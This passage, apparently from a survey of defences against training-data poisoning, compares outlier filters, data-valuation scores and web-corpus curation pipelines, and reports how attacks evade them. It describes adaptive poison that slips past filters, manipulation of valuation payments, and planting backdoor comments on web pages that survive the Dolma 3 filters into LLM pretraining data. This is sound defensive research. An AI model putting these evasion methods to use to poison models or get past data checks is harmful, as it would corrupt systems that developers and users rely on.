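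The separation can fail when a trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10 images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the silhouette score on natural backdoors, which are trigger-like patterns that models respond to even without an attack. Sets containing these patterns scored no higher than clean sets, and some clean sets scored higher.

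#### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, they subtract the average representation from every example's representation r(x) and find v, the direction in which the results vary most. The score is the squared distance from the average along that direction:

score(x) = ((r(x) − average) · v)²

The developer must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method then removes 1.5 times that many examples from each class, starting with those that score highest, and retrains the network from scratch.

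The spectral score works in nearly the opposite way to the subspace score. The older subspace filter flags points that the main directions fail to explain, so a group of poisons can escape by creating a main direction of its own. The spectral method looks for poison along such a direction, so it uses the attacker's coordination to detect the attack.

To see why poison creates such a direction, suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and the averages of the clean and poisoned representations are a distance D apart. The gap adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the averages. If that is large compared with the natural variance, v will point roughly along this line. Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups separate, apart from a small share of each, if

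D² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. The next table converts the condition into distances.

| Poisoned share of the class | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the best constant. Still, the table shows why a small number of poisoned examples is a problem for this filter. The rarer they are, the further they must lie from the clean data for the proof to apply.

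Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 poisoned images in one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 clean images per class. The triggers were single coloured pixels or small shapes. The filter removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 main tests. In the worst test, it missed 57 of 250, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2%. Across the main tests, the success rate after retraining was within about a percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%, although with a limit of 250 poisoned images, the filter discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, about 7.5% of the dataset.

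A class with more natural variety should be harder to filter, so the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class. The method still left at most six poisoned images in any test. The result is encouraging, but the tests used ordinary attacks with false labels and visible triggers, none of them designed to avoid the score.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) includes the method in a newer defence, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code. Every attack configuration tested in the 2025 paper could reach 100% success, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

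#### SPECTRE

The direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose the clean images of a class vary mostly in brightness, with a variance of 100, and have a variance of 1 in some other direction. The attacker poisons 5% of the class and shifts those images by 10 in the second direction. This raises the variance in that direction by 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75, to about 5.75. Brightness still varies far more, so filtering by spectral score removes unusually bright or dark images. If the poisoned images have average brightness, they all stay, and their share of the class rises.

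SPECTRE, a later filter, corrects for this by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them so that clean data would vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variances become 1 for brightness and 5.75 for the other direction, so the poison stands out. SPECTRE then gives each example a QUE (quantum entropy) score, which at one extreme setting is the distance along the direction of greatest remaining variance.

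The developer does not know which data is clean, so SPECTRE has to estimate the clean variances from the mixture of clean and poisoned data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows why an ordinary estimate fails. The ordinary estimate includes the poison's contribution of 4.75, so rescaling reduces both variances to 1 and erases the difference between them. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which a minority of planted points cannot shift very far.

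SPECTRE's success has varied between datasets. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack against distilled datasets, small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE detected the poison for SVHN, a collection of house-number photos, but could not separate it for CIFAR-10 or STL10, which both contain photos of objects. Outlier filters also failed on language-model data in *Phantom Transfer*.

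### Loss can point either way

Loss is an appealing score because every training program already computes it. Early in training, a picture of a truck labelled "deer" has a high loss, so removing the highest-loss examples removes many accidental labelling mistakes.

Backdoored images often have a low loss early in training, because models tend to learn a shared trigger quickly. A filter that removes high-loss examples therefore keeps them, and so does Co-teaching, which selects low-loss examples for training.

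Removing low-loss examples instead would catch some backdoors but keep mislabelled examples, as Zeng and colleagues found when they compared ways to pick a clean sample. It would also remove the clearest clean examples. It also matters when the loss is measured, because once a network has memorised its training labels, clean, mislabelled and backdoored examples may all have a loss near zero.

Koh and colleagues found that indiscriminate poison need not have a high loss either. One older attack repeatedly added the points that the current model predicted worst. Even after the researchers improved this attack, the loss filter held the error on Enron to 10%. They then changed the attack to aim for a particular bad model and to use only points that this model would fit well. If the attack worked, the defender's model would end up close to the bad one, so the poison would have a low loss. This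 version raised the error to 23.7%.

This disguise depends on the attacker correctly predicting the defender's model. When the defender trained with a different loss function or stopped after a single pass through the data, the loss filter removed much of the damage. These changes did little to improve the other four filters. Keeping training details secret could therefore help a developer, though an attacker who expects this can leave a wider safety margin.

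### Poison that stands out from its neighbours

In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) had more success with a filter for spoken commands. Their training set held 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes. The main attack added a quiet clap to about 5,400 recordings of miscellaneous words and labelled them "left". When the clap was added to test recordings of miscellaneous words, a model trained on this data classified 99.75% of them as "left".

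The defence ignores the labels at first. It trains a network called DINO, which learns by matching its outputs for different noisy versions of the same recording, then uses k-means to sort the resulting representations into 1,000 clusters. The filter keeps only the recordings with the most common label in each cluster. A second round uses the remaining labels to adjust the representations so that the classes separate better, then clusters and filters all the original recordings again.

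| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Random removal | 29.8% | 30.0% | 99.5% |
| Activation clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% |
| DINO clusters, two rounds | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.25% |

The spectral filter removed most of the poisoned recordings but did not stop the attack, because about 1,600 remained and a few dozen were enough for it to work. Both older filters probably did poorly because genuine recordings were the minority in the class "left". There were only 3,577 of them, and poison made up about 60% of the class.

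DINO could separate the poison because the clap was quiet and the labels were false. A recording of another word with a faint clap still sounded mostly like that word, so DINO placed it among similar recordings, where the label "left" was rare. The method in effect checks labels using representations that the false labels cannot distort, much like the DINOv2 checks that Dey and Islam tested on images.

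Thebaud and colleagues tried eleven versions of the attack, varying the classes and the sound, volume and position of the trigger. The filter removed more than 98% of the poison in nine of them. In another, which used a dog's bark as the trigger, it removed 97.6%, yet the attack still succeeded 22% of the time. In the last, which used a clap at half volume instead of a tenth, it removed only 0.02%. The loud clap was presumably the most noticeable feature of the recordings, so DINO grouped them by the clap, and "left" became the usual label in their clusters.

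The researchers also tried to remove less clean data by filtering only the class that looked most suspicious. In the main test, this cut the share of clean recordings removed from 5.5% to 0.26%. But when the attacker used a smaller source class and planted only about 300 recordings, the filter picked the wrong class, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

### Testing against an adaptive attacker

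Thebaud and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, but their volume experiment suggests that someone who knew how the filter worked could make the trigger louder. The attacker could also use recordings that already belonged to the class "left", so that no label was false.

Koh and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers must test any defence against attacks designed specifically to defeat it. Tests against older attacks only show that the defence stops attackers who are unaware of it.

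A proper test of a filter gives the attacker the scoring rule, the threshold and the training method, lets the attacker redesign the poison, and measures how harmful the new poison is. When Dey and Islam did this with flipped labels, the disguised attack got past the filter but lost most of its strength. A filter that weakens attacks this way is still useful. However, the spam attacks of Koh and colleagues passed five filters and remained very damaging.

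Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed how researchers tested defences in 183 papers on backdoor defences published at leading AI and security conferences from 2018 to 2025. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This count does not support the statement in the review's introduction that defences are "almost never" tested this way. However, it does not show how hard the adaptive attackers tried, and a weak adaptive test can be as misleading as none.

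Other parts of the tests were often easy for the defence. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of tiny images, while only about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet. The newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021. Most attacks had false labels and visible triggers, and only 9 papers measured how well the attack was hidden.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. Spectral signatures did poorly on CIFAR-100, where attack success after filtering rose from 41% to 95% as the poison rate increased. Class size may explain much of this, because researchers state poison rates as a share of the whole dataset and CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class. An attack that relabels 1% of the dataset into a single class adds 500 poisoned images to 500 clean ones, compared with 5,000 clean ones in CIFAR-10. The table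 shows how quickly the poisoned share of a CIFAR-100 class grows with the poison rate.

| Poison rate in the whole dataset | Approximate poisoned share of the attacked class | Average attack success after spectral filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 41% |
| 1% | 50% | 64% |
| 5% | 83% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

Tran and colleagues' proof assumes that less than half of a class is poisoned, so its guarantee didn't apply in three of these four settings. Abad and colleagues also used each defence's default settings, and acknowledge that this probably understated what several could do. The spectral filter in particular depends on the developer's estimate of how much poison there is. But a real defender doesn't know the amount of poison either, and has no attack success rate to tune the filter against.

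The ranking of defences also changed with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift left a model with about 12% accuracy, which is too low to be useful. On ImageNet, it was the only defence that worked, with attack success of at most 1% and accuracy between 66% and 80%.

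## Scoring the value of each example

An outlier filter discards unusual examples, although some of them may be the most useful in the dataset. Data valuation instead gives each example a score for how much it helps or harms the trained model. Developers can use the scores to discard the worst examples, decide what to collect next, or decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data. The scores may also help find poisoned examples, which harm the model by definition, but only if the developer measures the kind of harm they do.

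### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Most valuation methods start from a utility U(S), the performance of a model trained on a set of examples S. Developers usually measure it as accuracy on a validation set, which they keep out of training like a test set. The simplest value for an example z in a dataset D is its leave-one-out score:

value(z) = U(D) − U(D without z)

Reject On Negative Impact, the spam-filter defence that Nelson and colleagues tested, worked on nearly the same principle, with 50 messages as the validation set.

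Leave-one-out undervalues examples that have substitutes. In a hypothetical training set with two nearly identical spam emails, A and B, and one legitimate email, C, it would undervalue A and B.

| Training emails | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A, B or C alone, or A and B | 60% |
| C together with A, B or both | 90% |

Removing only A changes nothing, because the model learns the same thing from B. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 30 points for C. But a developer who trusted these scores and discarded both A and B would lose 30 points of accuracy.

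Data Shapley, a method from 2019, deals with this by borrowing the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. It averages what example i adds to every subset S of the other examples:

value(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (U(S with i) − U(S))

Here n is the number of examples. The weights make the formula equivalent to adding the examples one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much accuracy rises when example i is added.

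| Order of arrival | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8.3 | 8.3 | 23.3 |

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule with four properties. The values add up to the total gain, here 40 points. Examples with the same effect get the same value, and an example that never has any effect gets zero. If the developer adds two utilities together, each example's value is the sum of its values under the two.

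### What a backdoored example is worth

Suppose an attacker adds a fourth email, D, an ordinary legitimate message correctly labelled "ham", with one odd word inserted as a trigger for later spam. No validation email contains that word, so D has the same effect as C on how the model classifies the validation emails. Accuracy stays at 90% when D is added to the other three, and replacing C with D doesn't change the accuracy for any subset.

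Every email now has a leave-one-out score of zero, because each has a substitute. Each has a Shapley value of 10 points, down from 23.3 for C, so the backdoored email is worth exactly as much as each honest one. C and D must tie because examples with the same effect always get the same Shapley value.

A cruder attacker might send a message containing nothing except the odd word. If the message never affects validation accuracy, its value is zero. That would be the lowest score here, but in a dataset of 50,000 examples most values are close to zero, and accidentally mislabelled examples often have negative values. A developer who discards everything below zero would remove those mislabelled examples but keep the attacker's backdoor message.

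An accuracy-based value measures only how much an example improves accuracy on the validation set. Like an ordinary accuracy test, it can miss a backdoor if no validation example contains the trigger. The developer could expose the backdoor by adding correctly labeled emails with the trigger to the validation set, but would have to know the trigger first. Ordinary errors and indiscriminate attacks are easier to catch because they tend to damage predictions on ordinary inputs.

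### Cheaper estimates

Exact leave-one-out scores require retraining the model once per example, and exact Shapley values require training a model on every subset of the examples. Just 20 examples have more than a million subsets. Researchers therefore use approximations.

KNN-Shapley replaces the real model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. In its simplest form, the classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. To score the training data against one validation example, the program sorts the n training examples from nearest to farthest. Let m(i) be 1 if the i-th example has the correct label and 0 if it does not. The exact Shapley values then follow one by one, starting with the farthest:

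value(n) = m(n) / n

value(i) = value(i + 1) + (m(i) − m(i + 1)) / i

If the validation email is spam and the three training emails, from nearest to farthest, are labeled "spam", "ham" and "spam", the farthest scores 1/3, the middle one scores 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest scores −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The program repeats this for every validation example and averages the results. In this version, the i-th nearest example can gain or lose at most 1/i, so a training email unlike anything in the validation set scores close to zero whatever its label.

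Influence functions, a tool from classical statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means a helpful example, the influence of training example z on validation example v is

influence(z, v) = ∇L(v) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) points in the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on z fastest. The matrix H describes the curvature of the average training loss. The score is positive when training on z also lowers the loss on v, and it grows with the length of z's gradient. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the approximate rise in loss on v if the developer removes z. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks, and H is enormous for a large model. Researchers have found approximations that work for larger models, and some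 developers use related gradient scores to screen fine-tuning data for language models.

### Comparing training data with validation data

Two newer methods avoid the question of model accuracy by comparing the training set directly with clean validation data. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023) proposed one of them in *LAVA*. It uses optimal transport, which measures the least work needed to turn one collection into another, like reshaping one pile of earth into a second. The cost of matching a training example (x, y) with a validation example (x′, y′) is

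cost = d(x, x′) + c × W(y, y′)

where d is the distance between their features, W is the distance between all training examples labelled y and all validation examples labelled y′, and c is a weight. A picture of a truck labelled "deer" is expensive to match. Pairing it with a real deer means a large feature distance, and pairing it with a real truck means a large label distance.

The solver that finds the matching with the smallest total distance also produces a number f(i) for each training example, which reflects how much that distance would grow if the example carried more weight. LAVA's value for an example is the average of the other examples' numbers minus f(i), so examples that increase the distance between the training and validation sets score low. Just and colleagues proved that, under smoothness assumptions, this distance helps to bound a model's loss on the validation data. They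 trained the network that produces the features on the validation set alone, so that poisoned training examples would not affect the features.

The table shows how many images a developer would have to remove. The LAVA tests mainly used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 clean validation images. The traffic-sign test used 12,360 validation images, and the figure for wrong labels comes from a test with only 2,000.

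| Flaw | Bad images | Images removed | Bad images found | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor: square added, relabelled "airplane" | 2,500 | 10,000 | At least 80% | Up to 8,000 |
| Backdoor: cartoon blended into traffic signs | 1,764 | 5,000 | 100% | About 3,200 |
| Clean-label targeted attack | 50 | 11,000 | 80% | About 11,000 |
| Heavy random noise in the image | 12,500 | Under 15,000 | 100% | Under 2,500 |
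| Random wrong labels | 12,500 | 25,000 | 80% | About 15,000 |

LAVA clearly did best on noise, the flaw most like a broken sensor. In the first backdoor test, up to 500 poisoned images would remain after the developer discarded a fifth of the data, and 500 is the larger of the two amounts that Tran and colleagues planted in the same dataset. In the targeted attack, the attacker faintly blended one picture of a cat into 50 pictures of frogs so that the model would call that cat a frog. Removing 11,000 images with LAVA found about 40 of the 50, whereas removing as many at random would have found 11. The model's confidence that the cat was a frog fell below 40%, but fewer than one in 250 of the removed images was poisoned.

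TracIn-Clean also found the first backdoor much better than most rivals, even though its score is tied to clean performance. It adds up how the loss on validation data changes as the model trains on each example. The poisoned images had false labels, so they probably did some visible harm to clean performance before the model learned the trigger. Scores of this kind are least able to detect poison like email D, which teaches the model something correct about ordinary inputs.

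LAVA has a related weakness, since it finds fewer mislabeled images when they resemble the class they are hidden in. When Just and colleagues hid pictures of deer in the truck class, LAVA found about 94% of them within the first 500 images it flagged. For cats hidden among dogs, it found about 45%. An attacker could probably exploit this by keeping poison close to the clean data. Just and colleagues tested LAVA on existing attacks that weren't designed to evade it, and they acknowledge that poison made to resemble clean data could defeat it.

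### KAIROS and the amount of clean data

Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) argue in *KAIROS* that LAVA's shortcut often ranks examples wrongly. In one comparison, only 60 of its top 100 examples matched the top 100 by exact leave-one-out distance, meaning the change in the distance between datasets when an example is removed. Their own method matched 99. It scores an example's features by

value(x) = average similarity to validation examples − average similarity to other training examples

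The similarity of two examples falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A separate term lowers the score when the prediction of a classifier trained on the validation data differs from the example's label.

The feature score can turn an attacker's coordination into evidence, because poisoned examples resemble each other and have no counterparts in the validation set. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of the training images are nearly identical poisons. Their similarity to each other is 1, and their similarity to clean images is 0.2. Clean images have a similarity of 0.4 to each other. A poisoned image then scores

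0.2 − (0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.2) = −0.024

while a clean one scores 0.4 − (0.97 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 0.2) = 0.006. The gap is 0.03. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it shrinks to 0.001. If similarities to the validation examples have a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over 300 of them leaves a random error of about 0.006, so rare poison would disappear in the noise.

Zhu and colleagues compared KAIROS with LAVA, KNN-Shapley, Data-OOB and DVRL. Data-OOB trains many models on random resamples of the data and scores each example by how well the models not trained on it predict its label. DVRL learns weights for the examples by trial and error. Most tests used 10,000 training examples and 300 clean validation examples. With 20% of the data corrupted by ordinary noise or wrong labels, KAIROS ranked first in six of eight tests and second in the other two.

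For malicious data, they used two attacks on CIFAR-10 with 3% poison and two on news text with 10%.

| Attack | Results |
|---|---|
| Images with a visible trigger | KAIROS did best, and LAVA did poorly |
| Cat blended into frogs | LAVA was slightly ahead at first, and Data-OOB did poorly |
| Correctly labelled text in a telltale style | KAIROS did best, and LAVA and Data-OOB did poorly |
| Harmful fine-tuning data for a language model | KAIROS and LAVA did about equally well, and Data-OOB was unusable |

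KNN-Shapley and DVRL were weaker than KAIROS in all four comparisons. Zhu and colleagues present these results as curves and give no detection percentages, so it is hard to say how much poison would survive at a particular cut-off. The writing-style result is encouraging because the labels were correct and no single word identified the poison. However, 3% and 10% are high poison rates, and no attacker adapted the poison to evade KAIROS.

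The comparison is also harder for LAVA than its original tests, because it uses 300 validation examples instead of 10,000. In a test with noisy film reviews, LAVA needed 9,000 clean examples to match the detection accuracy that KAIROS reached with 30. KAIROS is therefore more practical when clean data is scarce, but its advantage on trigger images might be smaller for a developer with thousands of clean images. Both methods need validation data free of poison, like other defences that use a trusted clean sample.

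### Raising a score on purpose

When sellers are paid according to how valuable their data is scored to be, they have a reason to manipulate the score even if they don't want to harm the model. A poisoner could use the same techniques to get examples past a filter that keeps only high-scoring data.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a developer who regularly retrains a model and pays data suppliers. For each validation example, suppliers earn a fixed amount for each of their training examples that ranks among the 100 most influential. The attacker may change real examples only slightly and cannot see the developer's training set, validation set or scores.

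Their Shadow Attack requires the attacker to have similar data and know roughly how the developer trains. The attacker trains stand-in models and adjusts the images to raise their estimated influence on those models. The Outlier Attack requires only query access to the developer's current model. The attacker alters each image to make the model less confident in the correct label, without changing the label. This raises the example's loss, which usually makes its gradient longer, and a longer gradient can produce a larger influence score. The next table gives the attacker's share of all payments before and after the images are altered. TRAK is a method that traces predictions to training examples through a simplified version of the network.

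| Data and scoring method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), influence functions | 0.98% → 4.77% | 0.98% → 6.31% |
| A smaller digit collection, Data Shapley | 1.52% → 4.35% | 1.12% → 2.18% |
| MNIST, TRAK | 1.12% → 4.67% | 1.12% → 6.68% |
| CIFAR-10, TRAK | 0.95% → 2.13% | 0.95% → 1.76% |
| Shakespeare text, TRAK | Not tested | 0.35% → 0.92% |

The Outlier Attack multiplied the payment by 1.9 to 6.4, while random changes of the same size to the images had little effect. About nine-tenths of the training data in the main image tests stayed the same from one round to the next, which favoured the attacker. If a developer replaced more of the data, the old model would predict the new scores less accurately.

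Some scores reward strange examples even when nobody is attacking. The memorization score of a labelled example z is

P(model gives z its label, trained with z) − P(model gives z its label, trained without z)

A high score means that the model could not have learned the label from other examples. Mislabelled examples can score high, but so can rare, genuine ones, which is why some researchers treat a high score as a sign of value. Suppose an annotator labels an image of a truck "deer" by accident. If models give the image that label 95% of the time when they have trained on it and 1% of the time otherwise, it scores 0.94 out of 1. A developer who kept the highest-scoring data would keep the mistake. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) note that one common substitute for this score also picks out mislabelled and conflicting examples.

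Do and colleagues then showed how a seller could exploit the higher scores given to unusual examples. The seller treats an image as a table of numbers, computes its pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse) and rescales the result into a new image, keeping the original label. The seller does not need to know the other data or the exact scoring method. With ten such images in CIFAR-10, the average memorization score rose from 0.23 to about 0.66 in one type of network. With 1,000 images it rose only to about 0.32, presumably because the model could learn from the altered images as a group.

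These images look nothing like the originals, so a human reviewer would probably reject them. Do and colleagues reply that manual inspection does not scale and that odd-looking data can still be useful. Both points are fair, but an automatic outlier filter does scale and might catch many of the images. The Outlier Attack, which changes images only slightly, is therefore a more serious threat to a developer who also filters for appearance.

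The party that calculates the scores can cheat too. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) left the data unchanged but trained a different model to give a chosen example a high influence score. On a collection of pet photos, they moved 88% of the chosen examples to first place while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy, and 94% when they allowed a larger loss. They used simple linear classifiers on top of a pretrained network, and proved that no model can raise the scores of certain examples. Still, the experiment shows that two models with similar accuracy can rank the same data very differently, which is a reason to be careful with influence scores even when everyone is honest.

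### Misreporting data in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. A central server might then use Shapley values to divide the proceeds. To calculate these values, the server asks the organisations to train further models on various subsets of their data, but it cannot check whether they use the right subsets. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how to exploit this.

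A client's total Shapley value is a weighted sum of the utilities of all the subsets. The weight on a subset is positive if the client owns a larger share of the subset's data blocks than of the whole dataset, and negative if it owns a smaller share. A client that owns 4 of 12 blocks therefore benefits from high utility when the server requests two of its blocks and one from another client. It benefits from low utility when the server requests one of its blocks and eight from others, because that would suggest that the others' data performs poorly without its own. The client can secretly use all its data in the first case and poison its block in the second.

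In three types of federated learning with three clients each, this raised the cheating client's Shapley value by 106% to 210%. Leave-one-out scores rose by up to 53,265%, from a starting value near zero. The false values also led to worse choices of data. In one test, a model trained on the two highest-scoring blocks was 83.5% accurate, compared with 89.9% when all the clients were honest.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, Truth-Shapley, calculates each client's total value from models that use only complete client datasets, then divides that total among the client's blocks. A client that manipulates a partial dataset can shift value between its own blocks but cannot raise its total. Zheng and colleagues proved that honest reporting gives each client its highest expected value, given what it believes about the others, provided that it also believes its full dataset produces the best model. The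 attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley in their experiments. The guarantee covers only what clients do during valuation, so a client that put a backdoor into its dataset from the start could report that dataset honestly and still receive full value.

### Splitting data and faking identities

Sellers can also change how many people appear to be supplying data. Burnat and Davidson (2026) give an example in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. Two sellers, A and B, each hold half of something that is worthless without the other half, such as the two sides of a translated text. The two halves together are worth one unit, and the Shapley rule gives each seller 1/2. If A splits its half between two accounts and all three parts are necessary, each account gets 1/3, so A receives 2/3. With k accounts, A's share is k/(k + 1), or about 91% with ten accounts.

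Burnat and Davidson proved that no payment rule can give every reported identity its exact Shapley value and also make false identities unprofitable in all cases. The Banzhaf value, which gives every subset the same weight, can remove the gain from false identities in this example. Under it, A would receive 1/2 in total with two accounts and 3/8 with three. But Banzhaf values don't always add up to the total gain, which makes them awkward for dividing a fixed payment.

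Lee and colleagues studied this problem in marketplaces that treat each supplier's dataset as a single unit. A supplier can split its dataset among several companies, which they call a shell company attack. They proved that this raises the supplier's total payment on average when the benefit of extra data levels off in a particular way. Their Faithful Group Shapley value gives each supplier the sum of the Shapley values of its individual examples, so regrouping the same examples changes nobody's payment. In the translation case, if each of the three parts were a single example, A would receive 2/3 whether or not it split its data. Lee and colleagues proved that the Faithful Group Shapley value is the only rule that keeps suitable group versions of the four Shapley properties and is unaffected by how other suppliers group their data. It does not stop a seller from adding copies or paraphrases,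 because these change the set of examples.

To handle copies, Burnat and Davidson propose grouping examples that appear to have the same origin, using evidence such as matching files, similar content or licence records. The calculation treats each group as one participant, represented by a standard version. On artificial classification tasks, sellers who made copies and near-copies under false names earned 1.74 times their honest payment with ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times with grouping.

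Under this method, a seller gains nothing by using false names if the manipulation leaves the groups and their representatives unchanged and the division of money within a group doesn't reward extra names. When the evidence is imperfect, a formula gives an upper limit on the gain, based on how much data escapes its proper group and how far the scores shift. Grouping by similarity offers no protection against a seller who splits a dataset into parts that have nothing in common. To prevent that, the marketplace needs to link accounts or check identities.

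These remedies make payments harder to manipulate, but they were not designed to find backdoors. If four suppliers each provided one of the emails A to D, Truth-Shapley and the Faithful Group Shapley value would both give the backdoored email its 10 points. It would also get 10 points if the two spam emails formed one group, the two legitimate emails formed another, and each group's value were divided equally.

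## Curating web text for language models

Scoring every example's effect on a model is impractical for a pretraining corpus, which may start from hundreds of billions of web pages. Developers instead use a curation pipeline, a fixed series of automatic checks that take little compute. The checks are meant to remove garbled, repetitive or unwanted pages, but any text an attacker plants on the web must also pass them.

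### From web page to training text

Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 language models, has one of the best-documented pipelines. The pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. The table lists its steps for web text, with figures from *Olmo 3* (2025).

| Step | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Which parts of the HTML file are readable text | Drops code and menus |
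| Address filter | Whether the web address contains a blocked word | Removes 0.9% of documents |
| Length filter | Whether the text is very short or very long | Removes 40% |
| Symbol filter | Whether enough of the characters are letters or digits | Removes 22% |
| Repetition filter | How much of the text repeats itself | Removes 13% |
| Line filter | Whether lines are mostly numbers or stock phrases such as "items in cart" | Removes 3% |
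| Language filter | How confidently a classifier identifies the text as English | Removes 2% |
| Sentence filter | Whether there are at least five sentences, few of them odd-looking | Removes 4% |
| Exact deduplication | Whether another document has identical text | Cuts 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion |
| Near-deduplication | Whether another document has nearly the same text | Leaves 9.8 billion |
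| Passage deduplication | Whether a passage of 500 bytes or more occurs elsewhere | Removes 14% of the remaining text |
| Quality classifier | How closely the text resembles chosen examples of good text | Ranks the remaining 9.7 billion documents |

Suppose a travel blog has an 800-word post about hiking, with a 38-word reader comment underneath. Text extraction will probably keep both. Rule-based filters then check the page's form. Many pipelines take these rules from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced them to remove low-quality text such as automatically generated pages and lists of search keywords. The hiking post easily passes the version listed in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), which requires a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, at least two common words such as "the", and a letter in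 at least 90% of its words.

The language filter keeps only pages that score at least 0.65 for English. This also removes some junk, because pages that score below 0.65 for every language usually contain no natural text, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023).

To find near-duplicates, the pipeline splits each page into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity of two pages is

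J = runs that occur in both pages / runs that occur in either page

Nobody can compare every pair among billions of pages, so a method called MinHash computes 286 short fingerprints for each page, in 26 groups of 11. Each fingerprint matches the corresponding one from another page with probability J. The program examines a pair more closely only if all 11 fingerprints match in at least one group, which happens with probability

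1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶

The chance that MinHash pairs two pages is about 90% at a similarity of 0.8 and about 1% at 0.5. Two different 800-word posts with the same 38-word comment have a similarity of only about 0.02, so MinHash will not pair them. At roughly 230 bytes, the comment is also too short for the passage filter to catch.

Finally, the quality classifier compares the page with examples of good text. For Dolma 3, these were mostly chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things simply. The pipeline sorts pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels within each topic. Developers can then discard the lowest levels and repeat the highest, for example by dropping the bottom 40% of a topic and including the top 5% seven times.

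None of these steps checks whether a page's claims are true or who wrote them. Developers usually choose filters by their effect on models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how this was done for FineWeb, another large public corpus, by training models on differently filtered data and comparing the results. This is the standard data-centric test, and it generally misses backdoors.

### Comments planted on other people's pages

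An attacker doesn't need to own a website to put text on it, because many sites accept comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

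They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl. To avoid harming real websites, they worked with archived copies and replaced the existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained them, 28.8% passed Dolma 3's rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the rest passed the quality classifier. Together these filters kept 5.5%, so the overall probability was

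0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but 0.13% is the better figure because it matches the measured rates.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who visited only pages with comments would need about 6,300.

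Posting the comments could be much harder than it looks from these numbers. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, at most 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. The simulation also left out moderators and spam filters, which would delete many comments before a crawler arrived. The target of 250 is only rough, because the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens and a planted comment has about 50.

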